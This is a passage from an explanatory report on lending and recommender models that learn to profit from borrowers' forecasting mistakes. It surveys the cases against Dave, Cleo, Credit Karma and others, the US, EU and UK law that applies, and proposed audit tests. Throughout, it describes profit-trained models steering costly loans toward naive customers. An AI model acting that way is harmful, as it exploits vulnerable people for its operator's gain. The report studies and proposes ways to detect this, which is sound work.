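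Dave structures each advance as an overdraft on a deposit account that it opens for the customer. It says that it charges no interest, and it has argued in court that it does not offer credit. In a separate case, *Russell v. Dave*, a federal district court rejected that argument. Rouzer reports that the judge treated the company's overdraft fees, express fees and tips as finance charges, and applied the 36% rate cap that protects members of the armed forces.

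Baltimore sued Dave in December 2025, and the district attorney of Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, has brought a similar case. Both alleged that the APR on Dave's advances could reach 2,500%. Dave replied that Baltimore had exceeded its powers by using a local ordinance to challenge Dave's prices, according to Law360's *Payday Lender Says Baltimore Oversteps Its Power With Suit*.

Despite these disputes, Dave applied in November 2026 to open a national bank. A national charter would let it charge rates above the caps in its customers' home states. The application has nothing to do with AI, but higher rates would make a model trained on profit more likely to target customers who keep coming back. Approval is far from certain. In September and November 2026, two other high-cost lenders, Enova and OppFi, dropped their attempts to buy national banks after community groups objected and regulators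 asked sceptical questions.

States are bringing similar cases against other apps. *Colorado AG takes on EWA provider EarnIn* (Pizzolato, September 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general sued EarnIn over alleged breaches of the state's lending laws. The state also disputes EarnIn's claim that its advances are "nonrecourse", meaning the company has no right to pursue a customer who does not repay.

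### How close each case comes to learned exploitation

None of the five is a clear case of software learning to exploit people's mistakes. In each one, either staff chose the practice that profited from mistakes, or the software did not single out the people likely to make them.

| Rank | Case | What the software did | What people did | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK insurers | Predicted who would accept a higher renewal price | Decided to raise prices at renewal | Regulator's finding about the market |
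| 2 | Credit Karma | Showed which message got more clicks | Wrote the false claim and kept using it | Alleged, then settled |
| 3 | Dave | Sets the size of each advance | Set the fees, wrote the advertisements, asked for tips | Alleged, with suits continuing |
| 4 | Cleo AI | No role in the main allegations | Wrote the advertisements, made cancelling hard | Alleged, then settled |
| 5 | Hello Digit | Caused overdrafts by mistake | Refused refunds and kept interest | Regulator's finding in a settled case |

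The insurers rank first because it was their models that sorted customers. Two customers who cost the same to insure could get different prices, and the one who understood less about the market tended to pay more. The case is not clear, though, because managers wanted to charge more to people who would stay, and they could easily have guessed that many of them would not know they were overpaying.

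Credit Karma is the next closest case, but it fits much less well. In its test, a message did better because it misled people. A fully automated version could have chosen that message without anyone understanding why, but Credit Karma's staff allegedly did understand. The company is also not accused of singling out the members most likely to be misled.

The order of Dave and Cleo is less certain, because the allegations against both are mainly about traps the companies designed. Dave ranks higher only because its model helps determine what a customer pays per dollar borrowed. Evidence about how either company trains its models could easily reverse the order.

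Hello Digit's algorithm did the most direct damage, but the company comes last because it earned nothing from the overdrafts. At a bank that tuned its software to raise fee income, the same overdrafts would have counted toward that goal.

The ranking also reflects what investigators could see. The cases against individual US companies rest largely on promises that customers could read and compare with what they got. The FCA found the insurers' pattern by collecting five years of price records and asking customers what they understood. If a lender's model steered naive borrowers towards honestly advertised loans, regulators would have no false promise to quote and could probably detect the practice only with data like the FCA's.

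## Which laws already forbid it?

A lender may break the law if its model directs costly loans at people who misjudge them, even if it describes the loans honestly and its staff never meant to exploit anyone. In US law, the ban on "abusive" practices fits this conduct best, but the CFPB has brought only one enforcement case of any kind since it changed its priorities. The UK's Consumer Duty also fits well. The EU's ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people covers only some of the borrowers who make these mistakes.

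### Taking unreasonable advantage

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. The first two bans came from older law. Congress added the third after the financial crisis because it thought regulators had enforced the older ones too narrowly, according to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*, which the agency issued in 2023. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a customer's ability to understand a term of the product, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

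- her lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- her inability to protect her interests in selecting or using it
- her reasonable reliance on the firm to act in her interests

The toy lender doesn't interfere with anyone's understanding, because it states both prices correctly. Offer A costs $30, and Offer B, which its model gives to applicants with low balances, costs $15 every two weeks. A case against the lender would have to show that it takes unreasonable advantage of borrowers.

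An enforcer would first need to show that the naive borrower did not understand a material cost. She knew the fee and that she could renew, but she expected to pay once and paid six times. The CFPB's 2023 statement would probably count this as a lack of understanding, since it says a customer can know that something might happen without realising that it is very likely. But when the CFPB rescinded the main parts of its payday rule in 2020, it argued that borrowers can understand a loan's risks without being able to predict how long they will stay in debt. If a court preferred the 2020 view, the ban would not cover most learned exploitation, because a model can profit from customers' errors in predicting their own behaviour even when they understand every term.

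The 2023 statement does not require the misunderstanding to be reasonable, to be caused by the lender, or to be shared by most customers. The lender therefore could not defend itself by showing that 30% of low-balance applicants repay B promptly and save $15 by having it.

To judge whether an advantage is unreasonable, the CFPB suggested asking whether the firm would still have benefited if the customer had understood. That is close to the correct-forecast test, which the toy lender would fail. The agency did not require an exact calculation and thought even a small advantage could be unreasonable.

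It is less certain whether an enforcer must prove intent. The statement says outright that intent need not be proved to show interference, but it does not say the same about unreasonable advantage. It defines taking advantage as making use of something for one's own benefit, and a lender could argue that it cannot make use of a mistake it does not know about. But the statement also says it is often unreasonable for a firm to be indifferent to bad outcomes that result from a customer's lack of understanding. A lender that sees B earning more from one group and never asks why can fairly be called indifferent.

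The closest case the statement cites is a 2022 order against Regions Bank. The CFPB found that the bank had charged at least $141 million in overdraft fees that many customers did not expect, because its way of processing payments was complex and counter-intuitive. Regions had not needed to hide a term or lie. But the order concerned how the bank processed payments, not a model that picked out particular customers.

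The other two grounds may help in some cases. The statement treats a customer as probably unable to protect her interests if she does not know what steps would protect them. This may apply to the toy lender's low-balance borrowers, who cannot choose A because each applicant sees only one offer. Reliance matters more for recommenders. A comparison site presents itself as helping people choose, and the CFPB said customers should be able to rely on it to do so without manipulation. A site whose software ranks loans by commission could break the ban even if it describes every loan honestly.

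### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission Act is older and applies to most industries. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that would affect their choice, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. The toy lender's strongest defence is that it said nothing false. An enforcer could reply that advertising a $15 fee is misleading when the lender's own records show that low-balance borrowers pay an average of $67.50. But the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive. When a company simply says nothing about a subject, the FTC generally considers whether the practice is unfair instead.

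A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh. This standard requires neither intent nor a false statement. Suppose the toy lender gives B to 100 low-balance applicants who would otherwise have received A.

| Borrowers | Change in fees for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 70 naive | $60 more | $4,200 more |
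| 30 who repay on the first due date | $15 less | $450 less |

The injury is much larger than the benefit, and the FTC accepts that small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. It is harder to say whether the naive borrowers could reasonably have avoided it. The lender would say they could have repaid after two weeks or gone elsewhere. An enforcer would answer that people don't avoid a cost they don't expect, and that the lender never showed these borrowers the cheaper loan. A court could accept either argument. Sheila Bair, who then chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Congress in 2007 that unfairness "can be a restrictive legal standard" and suggested adding the word "abusive".

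The FTC also has no authority over banks. It can sue a payday lender, a comparison site or a cash advance app, but not a bank whose overdraft software targets people who lose track of their balances. Its cases against Credit Karma, Cleo and Dave relied heavily on what those companies had told customers, so they did not settle how the ban on unfair practices applies to a lender that is honest with customers but uses a well-trained model to profit from their mistakes.

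### What the CFPB enforces in late 2026

On 1 December 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the bureau titled *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The review found that the bureau had started one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. The bureau had also dismissed or withdrawn 57% of its enforcement cases and closed 83% of its ongoing examinations. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026.

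Even a fully staffed CFPB would be unlikely to pursue the toy lender under its stated priorities. The CFPB's *2025 enforcement lookback* describes a focus on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, rather than cases based on "the perception that consumers made 'wrong' choices". An April 2025 CFPB memo also ruled out supervision under "novel legal theories", which would almost certainly include a claim that a model took unreasonable advantage of mistakes nobody at the firm had noticed.

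The agency may be selective in keeping its promise to avoid novel theories. It has also promised to crack down on discriminatory "debanking", meaning banks refusing or dropping customers, and Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that the two promises could conflict.

A change of leadership is unlikely to revive enforcement soon. Mark Paoletta, the CFPB's chief legal officer, became acting director in August (Berry 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). In September, the Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director on a party-line vote (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). Confirming a director would end a court-ordered freeze on mass layoffs (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*), and the agency has proposed cutting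 its workforce by 67%. House Republicans have also proposed giving Congress control of the bureau's budget and reducing several of its powers (Heltman 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*).

None of this repeals the ban on abusive practices. The CFPB generally has three years after discovering a violation to sue, so a future director could bring a case over what a lender's model is doing now.

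### The guidance it withdrew

In a single notice in May 2025, the CFPB withdrew many of the documents that explained how it read the law, including the 2023 statement on abusive practices. The Federal Register (2025) lists several others that bear on lending models and recommenders:

| Withdrawn guidance | Subject |
|---|---|
| Circular 2022-03 | Giving reasons for refusing credit when a complex algorithm made the decision |
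| Circular 2023-03 | Proper use of the sample forms for those reasons |
| Circular 2024-01 | Comparison sites and other digital intermediaries that steer customers towards particular products |
| Circular 2022-06 | Overdraft fees that customers could not have anticipated |

The circular on steering applied the idea of reasonable reliance to comparison sites that favour products for their own financial benefit. Withdrawing it removed the clearest federal warning to companies that tune their recommenders to raise commissions, but it did not make steering legal, because guidance is not binding.

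The CFPB said it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce compliance burdens. It added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final and that many of its responsibilities overlapped with those of other regulators, which makes those regulators more important.

### What states can do

State attorneys general can enforce the Dodd-Frank ban themselves, according to the Federal Register notice. But they cannot use it directly against national banks, which include some of the largest providers of overdrafts.

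Some states have similar bans. California's 2020 consumer finance law bans abusive practices and lets a state agency enforce the ban. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, in force since February 2026, extended the state's ban on deceptive practices to unfair and abusive ones, in wording close to Dodd-Frank's. Only the attorney general can enforce the new parts, so a borrower who renewed a loan five times could not sue under them herself.

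The CFPB has made this work harder. GAO reports that the bureau withdrew from joint enforcement with states and stopped taking part in multistate examinations. The bureau also plans to give less attention to firms in states with "ample authority" to supervise them, but has not defined the term or said which firms it means. A state would have to obtain a lender's model and several years of customer records on its own. The recent suits against Dave and EarnIn have mostly concerned prices, licences and promises, which are easier to prove.

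### Why discrimination law fits badly

Scholars of AI have studied lending discrimination more than any other part of this law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from treating applicants worse because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex, marital status or age, or because their income comes from public assistance, but it does not make people who misjudge their own borrowing a protected group.

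Suppose the toy lender has 100 applicants from each of two racial groups and gives B to everyone with a low balance. The two groups will get B at similar rates unless low balances are more common in one of them.

| | Given Offer B | Naive borrowers among them | Average fees per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal balances, each group | 50 | 35 | $48.75 |
| Unequal balances, first group | 60 | 42 | $52.50 |
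| Unequal balances, second group | 30 | 21 | $41.25 |

With equal balances, 70 naive borrowers pay $90 each and there is no racial difference for a court to examine. With unequal balances, the first group pays more on average, and its members might have a claim based on "disparate impact", the doctrine that a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group. But the lender could equalize the shares receiving B by giving it to another 30 people in the second group. The 63 naive borrowers who already had B would be no better off, and about six more naive borrowers would receive it.

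Langenbucher (2022) points out in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* that discrimination law requires establishing what caused a decision, while a machine-learning model may rely on correlated variables whose effects even the lender cannot separate. Langenbucher proposes shifting the discussion from discrimination towards rules designed for credit.

Even where customers' mistakes differ by race, the law gives little guidance on pricing. *“Price Discrimination” Discrimination* (Gillis, 2025) examines lenders that charge people more because they are willing to pay more, rather than because they are riskier. Gillis argues that this practice leads racial minorities and women to pay higher rates regardless of predicted default risk, and that the higher rates can themselves cause defaults. Bar-Gill and colleagues were more optimistic about such disparities, but they were writing about consumer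 goods in general, while Gillis was writing about credit.

Gillis finds that, under existing law, courts and regulators treat this kind of pricing as either entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable, with no consistent way of telling which. The article proposes using the bans on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices to weigh the size of the disparity against the legitimacy of the pricing strategy. A lender that profited from borrowers' mistakes would have a weak claim to legitimacy. But the proposal still focuses on disparities between protected groups, so it would add little when naive borrowers of every race pay too much.

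Disparate impact claims have also become harder to bring. A rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed the doctrine from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB had already stopped using the doctrine and told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. A model that learned its behaviour from data would rarely leave such evidence. Borrowers may still argue disparate impact, since it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

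### Reasons for refusal, but not for approval

ECOA also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. This duty still applies to decisions made by complex models, even though the CFPB has withdrawn the circular confirming this. The stated reasons can reveal why a model rejected an applicant, but learned exploitation usually works through approvals. The toy lender approves everyone, so this duty would not require it to explain any of its decisions.

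The duty to give reasons doesn't help an applicant who asks for loan A and accepts loan B instead, because the law treats the lender's offer of B as a refusal of A only if she declines it. A naive borrower accepts B because $15 looks better than $30. This is the mistake that the model profits from, and it also loses her the right to reasons.

A separate US rule requires a lender to notify a customer when it uses a credit report to give them materially worse terms than many of its other customers receive. The rule would not cover the toy lender, which relies on bank records. Where it does apply, the notice describes the role of the credit report but not how much the lender expects the customer to pay in renewals.

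### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts that person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so enforcers don't have to prove that anyone intended it. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and since that August violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

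The ban would still be difficult to use against the toy lender, because present focus and optimism are not on its list of vulnerabilities. A borrower who is short of money before every payday might qualify because of her economic situation, but a well-paid customer who keeps forgetting when her bills are due would not. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count. One example in the guidelines is a system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in severe financial difficulty.

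The harm must also be significant. An extra $60 in fees over twelve weeks might not be enough, although the Act allows for harm that builds up over time, and $60 matters more to someone with an empty account. Finally, the lender could argue that it didn't distort anyone's behaviour, because it made an honest offer and the borrower did what she would have done anyway. That argument would be harder to make if the lender used a model that chose the timing and wording of offers to catch people at weak moments.

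The Act also classes AI systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, which Gillis calls a rare designation for a private-sector use. It requires their providers to manage risks, document their work and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not delay the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The high-risk category may also not cover the system that matters most here, the one that decides which loan to show an applicant. A lender could keep that system separate from the one that assesses her creditworthiness, and only the latter clearly falls within the category.

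### Automated offers under the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Lenders must tell a customer when automated processing of her personal data has produced a personalised offer. If they use such processing to assess her creditworthiness, she can ask for an explanation and have a person review the decision.

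She learns from the notice that a machine chose the offer, but not what the machine's objective was, so the toy lender could comply by adding a sentence to Offer B. The directive's lending rules go further. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest and may lend only if she is likely to meet her obligations under the contract. That would exclude some borrowers who are heading for default, but not a naive borrower who pays every fee and eventually repays the loan.

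Its most useful provision may be the requirement that member states have measures, such as caps, to prevent excessively high interest rates or total costs, whether or not the lending is automated. As with the cap on overdraft fees, a low enough limit would reduce what a lender could earn by using a model to exploit borrowers' mistakes, without anyone having to prove what the model had learned.

### The UK Consumer Duty

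In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The Duty has applied since 31 July 2023 to products on sale and since 31 July 2024 to older products no longer on sale.

A firm can break these rules without deceiving anyone or meaning any harm. Under the FCA's guidance, for example, a firm breaches the requirement to act in good faith if it exploits customers' behavioural biases to create demand for a product. Firms must also monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, including groups that discrimination law doesn't protect. The toy lender would therefore have to compare what its low-balance customers pay with what its other customers pay. It would also struggle to call the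 harm unforeseeable, because its model chooses B when it predicts that these customers will renew.

The Duty does not require equal prices or forbid a firm to earn more from some customers than others, so the lender could argue that B is fair value for a service people choose. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty. Enforcement therefore depends in large part on how readily the FCA asks to see the monitoring data.

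### Can lenders know what a broad standard forbids?

The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents lenders, objected to the CFPB's 2023 statement soon after it appeared. The CFPB had blamed the financial crisis on mortgage lenders that profited from loans people could not repay, and used that history to argue that Congress meant the ban to reach whole business models. AFSA's *CFPB Goes too Far on Abusive Policy Statement* instead blames the crisis on a surge in unemployment and on rating agencies that had not allowed for falling house prices.

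A more practical objection is that lenders cannot tell in advance what the standard forbids. The 2023 statement requires no proof of substantial injury, no minimum number of confused customers and no measurement of the firm's gain. Any large lender has some customers who misunderstood something, so it could reasonably wonder which of its profits might count as abusive. The CFPB has added to the uncertainty by issuing one policy on abusive practices in 2020, rescinding it in 2021, publishing a very different one in 2023 and withdrawing that in 2025. A cautious lender might therefore refuse credit to people who would have used it well.

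The case for a broad standard is that a model trained to maximise profit can easily get around narrow rules. If regulators banned renewals but not new loans the next day, a model trained on total fees would favour customers who borrow again the next day, even if it had no information about the rule. A broad standard would cover those new loans as well.

The objection about uncertainty is also weaker for a lender with good data, because it can check before launch whether a model's extra profit comes from renewals and ask a sample of customers how many renewals they expect. A regulator could make the standard more predictable by protecting firms that run such a check and act on the result. Without that protection, a lender has some reason not to check, because the result could be used as evidence against it.

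The UK combines its broad duty with narrower rules that need little interpretation. Payday lenders there can renew a loan at most twice and charge at most 0.8% a day, less than the 1.07% the toy lender charges for Offer B. The limit on renewals is the same one that made the toy lender's model choose Offer A for everyone.

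## How could an audit detect it?

To detect learned exploitation, an audit would have to show that much of a model's profit comes from fees customers did not expect, and that the model steers costly offers towards the customers who fail to anticipate those fees. Five tests together could show both, if the auditor can see the lender's records and question its customers. The combined audit is a proposal, although regulators and researchers have run parts of it for other purposes.

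| Test | What the auditor does | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective review | Reads what the model maximises and which fees count | In part, for UK insurers and payday lenders |
| Forecast survey | Asks borrowers what they expect to pay, then checks what they pay | For the chance of reborrowing, but not for total fees |
| Targeting test | Checks whether offers follow predicted forecasting errors | No known example, but a similar audit compared borrowers by race and gender |
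| Cost-forecast experiment | Gives a random group an accurate forecast and measures the lender's lost profit | In part, because earlier experiments measured borrowing and not profit |
| Cutoff comparison | Compares people just above and just below a decision threshold | Yes, for UK payday loans, but without asking what borrowers expected |

### Reading the objective

The auditor first needs the formula or code for the objective, the outcomes in the training records, and the period over which the lender adds up its income. The auditor also needs to know how staff choose between finished models, because a lender could train several models to predict only default, then keep whichever one brings in the most fees.

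The calculation splits the model's predicted profit by source. This is the split for the toy lender's low-balance customers, who get Offer B, the payday loan.

| Source | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| First fee | $15.00 |
| Renewal fees | $52.50 |
| Default losses | −$14.00 |
| Total | $53.50 |

An auditor with the training data could leave out the renewal fees, retrain the model and see which customers get a different offer. In this example, every low-balance customer would get Offer A, the instalment loan, instead of B, because without the fees A would still earn $30 and B would earn $1.

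The period matters because payday lenders look beyond a single loan. The FCA's *Technical annexes* (2014), which accompanied its proposal to cap payday loan prices, describe lenders that would make a loan at an expected loss if they expected enough profit from the customer's later loans. Firms and credit reference agencies confirmed that lenders made decisions this way. An auditor who read only the profit formula for one loan would miss the income from reborrowing. Some lenders could do without a formula by giving new customers a small loan and offering larger ones to those who repaid it.

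The objective review can wrongly flag a system or wrongly clear it. Almost any lender counts renewal fees as income, and the customers who pay them may have planned to. Exploitation is still possible when the objective leaves out fees, because commissions can depend on renewal income.

### Asking borrowers what they expect to pay

For the forecast survey, the auditor asks a random sample of borrowers, as they accept a loan, how much they expect to pay in total. The auditor then needs a record of every fee these borrowers pay over the following months, and compares their answers with the records to calculate the unexpected-fee share.

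Of every 100 low-balance customers who get Offer B, 30 pay $15 and 70 pay $90, so the average is $67.50. All of them expected to pay $15. The share is therefore

(67.50 − 15) / 67.50 = 78%

If borrowers report their expectations accurately, a sample of 100 would usually put the share between about 75% and 80%. The calculation adds up fees rather than people, so it gives more weight to heavy users. This matters for overdrafts, where the customers who pay the most fees are surprised least often.

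Borrowers' survey answers are inexact. In a pilot of the Indiana survey, Allcott and colleagues found that people who could enter any number from 0 to 100 often chose 0, 50 or 100, so they offered eleven choices instead, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The survey did not reward accurate forecasts, though researchers often do. With a reward, a borrower who wanted to borrow less might have deliberately given a low number to give herself a reason to stay out of debt later.

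Random errors in people's answers cancel out in a group average, but only if the auditor counts overestimates as well as underestimates. Suppose every borrower pays $45 in fees, and half say they expect to pay $30 while the other half say $60. The average forecast is right, but an auditor who counted only the underestimates would find $7.50 of unexpected fees per borrower, or 17% of the total. Averaging can also hide real mistakes if one group's overestimates offset another's underestimates, so the auditor should report each group's results separately.

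A sudden rise in unemployment would also look like a forecasting error, because many borrowers would need more credit than anyone could have predicted. Allcott and colleagues checked for this and found that Indiana's unemployment rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points during the study. An auditor could repeat the survey at different times of year. Low participation is harder to fix. Only about one in six eligible Indiana customers agreed to take part, and people who answer surveys may also track their money more closely.

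A cheaper version is to ask customers afterward whether they borrowed more or less often than they expected. When the Indiana researchers did this, 36% of borrowers said they had taken payday loans more often than they expected, 25% said less often, and 39% said about as often. Accurate forecasters should be equally likely to err in either direction, so the gap between 36% and 25% suggests some underestimation. But it does not show how much the extra loans cost, and people may misremember what they expected.

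Customers' choices can also reveal what they expect. Suppose a bank raises its overdraft fee by $5 for new customers and finds that it must cut its annual maintenance fee by $10 to attract as many of them as before. Those customers are behaving as if they expect two overdrafts a year. If they go on to have six a year, they underestimated their overdrafts by four.

Heidhues and Kőszegi proposed a market test based on this idea. It compares how customers respond to a fee change before they sign up with how they respond to a surprise change after. The comparison could show whether people misjudge how often they will need an overdraft or how carefully they will avoid one, which affects who bears the waste. It would not show whether a lender's model targets the people who make these mistakes.

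### Separating targeting from ordinary mistakes

A high unexpected-fee share does not show that a model targets anyone. Three versions of the toy lender, each with equal numbers of steady and low-balance customers, illustrate why.

| How the lender assigns Offer B | Steady customers given B | Low-balance customers given B | Average fees, all customers | Unexpected-fee share, all customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
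| To everyone | 100% | 100% | $48.75 | 69% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | $39.38 | 43% |
| By the profit model | 0% | 100% | $48.75 | 54% |

The lender that gives everyone B has the highest share, although it treats all customers alike. The profit model has a lower share because it gives steady customers the loan with no surprises. An auditor who relied on the survey alone would rank the profit model, the only lender that targets mistakes, above one that does not.

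The targeting test checks whether the lender gives Offer B more often to the people likely to underestimate their fees most. The auditor uses the survey to estimate, from the lender's own data, how much each kind of customer underestimates her fees. On Offer B, the average is $15 for steady customers and $52.50 for low-balance ones. The auditor then applies these estimates to all applicants and compares how often the two groups get B, among people with the same default risk, income and need. The difference is 100 percentage points under the profit model and zero under the other two policies.

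Besides the lender's records, survey answers may help an auditor identify who makes mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite research in which two hypothetical survey questions helped predict who bought the most overpriced loans. An auditor could add similar questions to the forecast survey.

Deciding what to hold fixed is the hardest part. Low-balance customers have higher default losses on B, but only because more of them are naive and keep renewing. If the auditor compared only people with equal default risk on B, no low-balance customer could be matched with a steady one, and the test could not detect anything. Measuring risk on Offer A, which everyone repays, would be better. The two groups are then equally safe, so risk cannot explain why only one of them gets B.

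Need presents a similar problem. A customer who expects to owe money for twelve weeks needs a different loan from one who expects to repay in two. The auditor can therefore measure need by how long customers themselves expect to borrow. If low-balance customers had planned all five of their renewals, their predicted error would be zero and their stated plans would explain the offers. At the toy lender, everyone plans to borrow for two weeks, so planned use can't explain why the offers differ.

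An auditor who holds every input fixed would have no differences left to study, because a lending model usually gives the same offer to any two people with identical data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that the regressions auditors now use on algorithms like these are structurally invalid, and so may miss or mismeasure disparities. Controlling only for risk, income and need avoids the most obvious form of this problem. But it lets the lender argue that some other legitimate factor explains the pattern, and the auditor would have to check each claim.

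### An audit based on profit

An audit can avoid the problem of choosing controls by looking at what the lender earned. Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The researchers reasoned that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn similar returns from every group, so an unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged it.

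Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. By this measure, Black borrowers and men received relatively favourable prices. The platform did not plan this, since its target returns for both groups were among the highest.

Coots and colleagues traced the gaps to errors in predicting risk. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same inputs. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's prices fitted this explanation, because at any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers and women less often than men. The researchers also estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the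 platform's first offer. The gaps remained, so differences in how people shop for loans probably did not cause them.

An auditor could adapt this method by grouping borrowers by predicted forecasting error instead of race or gender. This proposed version would flag the toy lender, which earns $53.50 from each low-balance customer and $30 from each steady one. It requires only repayment records and a way to sort customers, so a regulator could use it as a first check on many lenders.

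The method compares profits, so it would miss exploitation in a competitive market. In the overdraft example with perfect competition, banks earned nothing extra from naive customers. The method could also raise false alarms. Customers who knowingly renew are profitable too, and the women in this study yielded higher returns apparently because the model mispredicted their risk, rather than because the women made mistakes about their loans.

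### Giving some borrowers an accurate forecast

The cost-forecast experiment is the most direct way to apply the correct-forecast test. The lender makes its usual offers but gives a randomly chosen group of applicants an accurate estimate of what they will end up paying. The auditor then compares average profit per applicant between this group and the other applicants, including those in both groups who turn the loan down.

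Suppose every naive low-balance customer believes the forecast. If the lender offers them only B and they decline it, the lender loses the $70 it would have earned from each of them. Average profit falls from $53.50 to $4.50 per applicant, so 92% of the profit depended on mistakes. If the lender also offers A and they choose it, average profit falls to $25.50, so 52% of the profit depended on mistakes. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which alternatives customers will have.

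Many people will ignore the forecast. If only a quarter of naive customers believed it and declined, profit would fall by $12.25, or 23%, and the auditor would greatly understate how much of the profit depends on mistakes. Asking customers afterward what costs they expect would help correct this. The auditor would find that the average estimate had risen by about $13, a quarter of the $52.50 needed to make it accurate. Multiplying the lost profit by four gives $49, which is right only if the people who ignored the forecast would have reacted like those who believed it.

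The forecast can also be wrong for an individual. The lender knows that 70% of low-balance customers renew, but not which ones. Telling all of them they will probably pay $90 could scare off people who would have repaid on time and benefited from B. An honest forecast would give the odds, although some people will find them easier to dismiss.

In a closely related experiment, Bertrand and Morse found that information about costs reduced payday borrowing. That result alone is not enough to calculate the lender's lost profit, which also depends on the lender's own borrowing costs and how often each customer would have renewed.

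### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Many lenders approve applicants whose credit score reaches a fixed cutoff and reject the rest. People who just reach the cutoff are very similar to those who just miss it, so a sudden difference in how the two groups fare afterwards is probably an effect of the loan. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2018) applied this method to UK payday loans from 2012 and 2013. The FCA, where two of the three researchers worked, supplied data on 37 lenders that made about 99% of the country's payday loans. Eleven of these lenders also provided credit scores and cutoffs. The main sample contained 735,192 first-time applicants.

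Rejected applicants could go to another lender, so missing the cutoff did not always mean going without a loan. The chance of getting a payday loan from any lender within seven days jumped by 45 percentage points at the cutoff. To find the effect of a loan, the researchers divided the jump in each outcome by the jump in borrowing. For example, a 14-point jump in missed payments would imply an effect of 14/0.45, or about 31 points.

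One study found that getting a payday loan made borrowers 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on other credit six to twelve months later, an increase of 67%. They were also a third more likely to exceed their overdraft limit. But in the first two or three months, borrowers were slightly less likely to run into some of these problems, so an audit that ended after eight weeks could have concluded that the loans did no harm.

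An audit also needs market-wide data. Gathergood and colleagues compare their results with another UK study, which found that getting a loan did no further damage to an applicant's creditworthiness. That study used data from one lender with about 2.3% of the market, and the data didn't show whether rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere. The lender also offered an unusual six-month loan, so the limited data may not fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

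The UK study provides strong evidence of harm to people near the cutoff, but little evidence about forecasting errors. Nobody asked the applicants what they expected, so some of those who later missed payments may have known the risk. The data also predate the UK's price cap and limits on renewals. The harm seemed smaller for people with higher scores, although evidence on people far from the cutoff is weaker.

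The toy lender approves everyone, so it has no approval cutoff. If its model scored customers on a continuous scale, an auditor could compare people on either side of the point where it switches from A to B. About 27% of customers near that point would be naive. Average fees would rise from $30 to about $35, of which about $20 would be unexpected. Fees average $67.50 across the whole low-balance group. The comparison would therefore detect the switch but badly underestimate its cost to the people most affected.

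### When a surprise is not a harm

A lender could fairly object that a surprised customer is not always worse off. Someone whose car breaks down may renew a loan she had planned to repay and be glad she could. The cost-forecast experiment handles this better than the survey does, because borrowers who still choose the loan after seeing the forecast do not reduce the lender's profit.

A regulator might also want to know whether better prediction of mistakes harms a market overall. Where the hidden charge distorts everyone's choices, the answer depends on how the waste grows with the charge. Nobody can observe that waste directly, but Heidhues and Kőszegi proposed inferring it from how firms respond to a tax on the charge. If *a* is the unexpected charge and τ is the tax rate, the quantity to measure is

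−(1 − τ) × (change in *a* for each unit change in τ)

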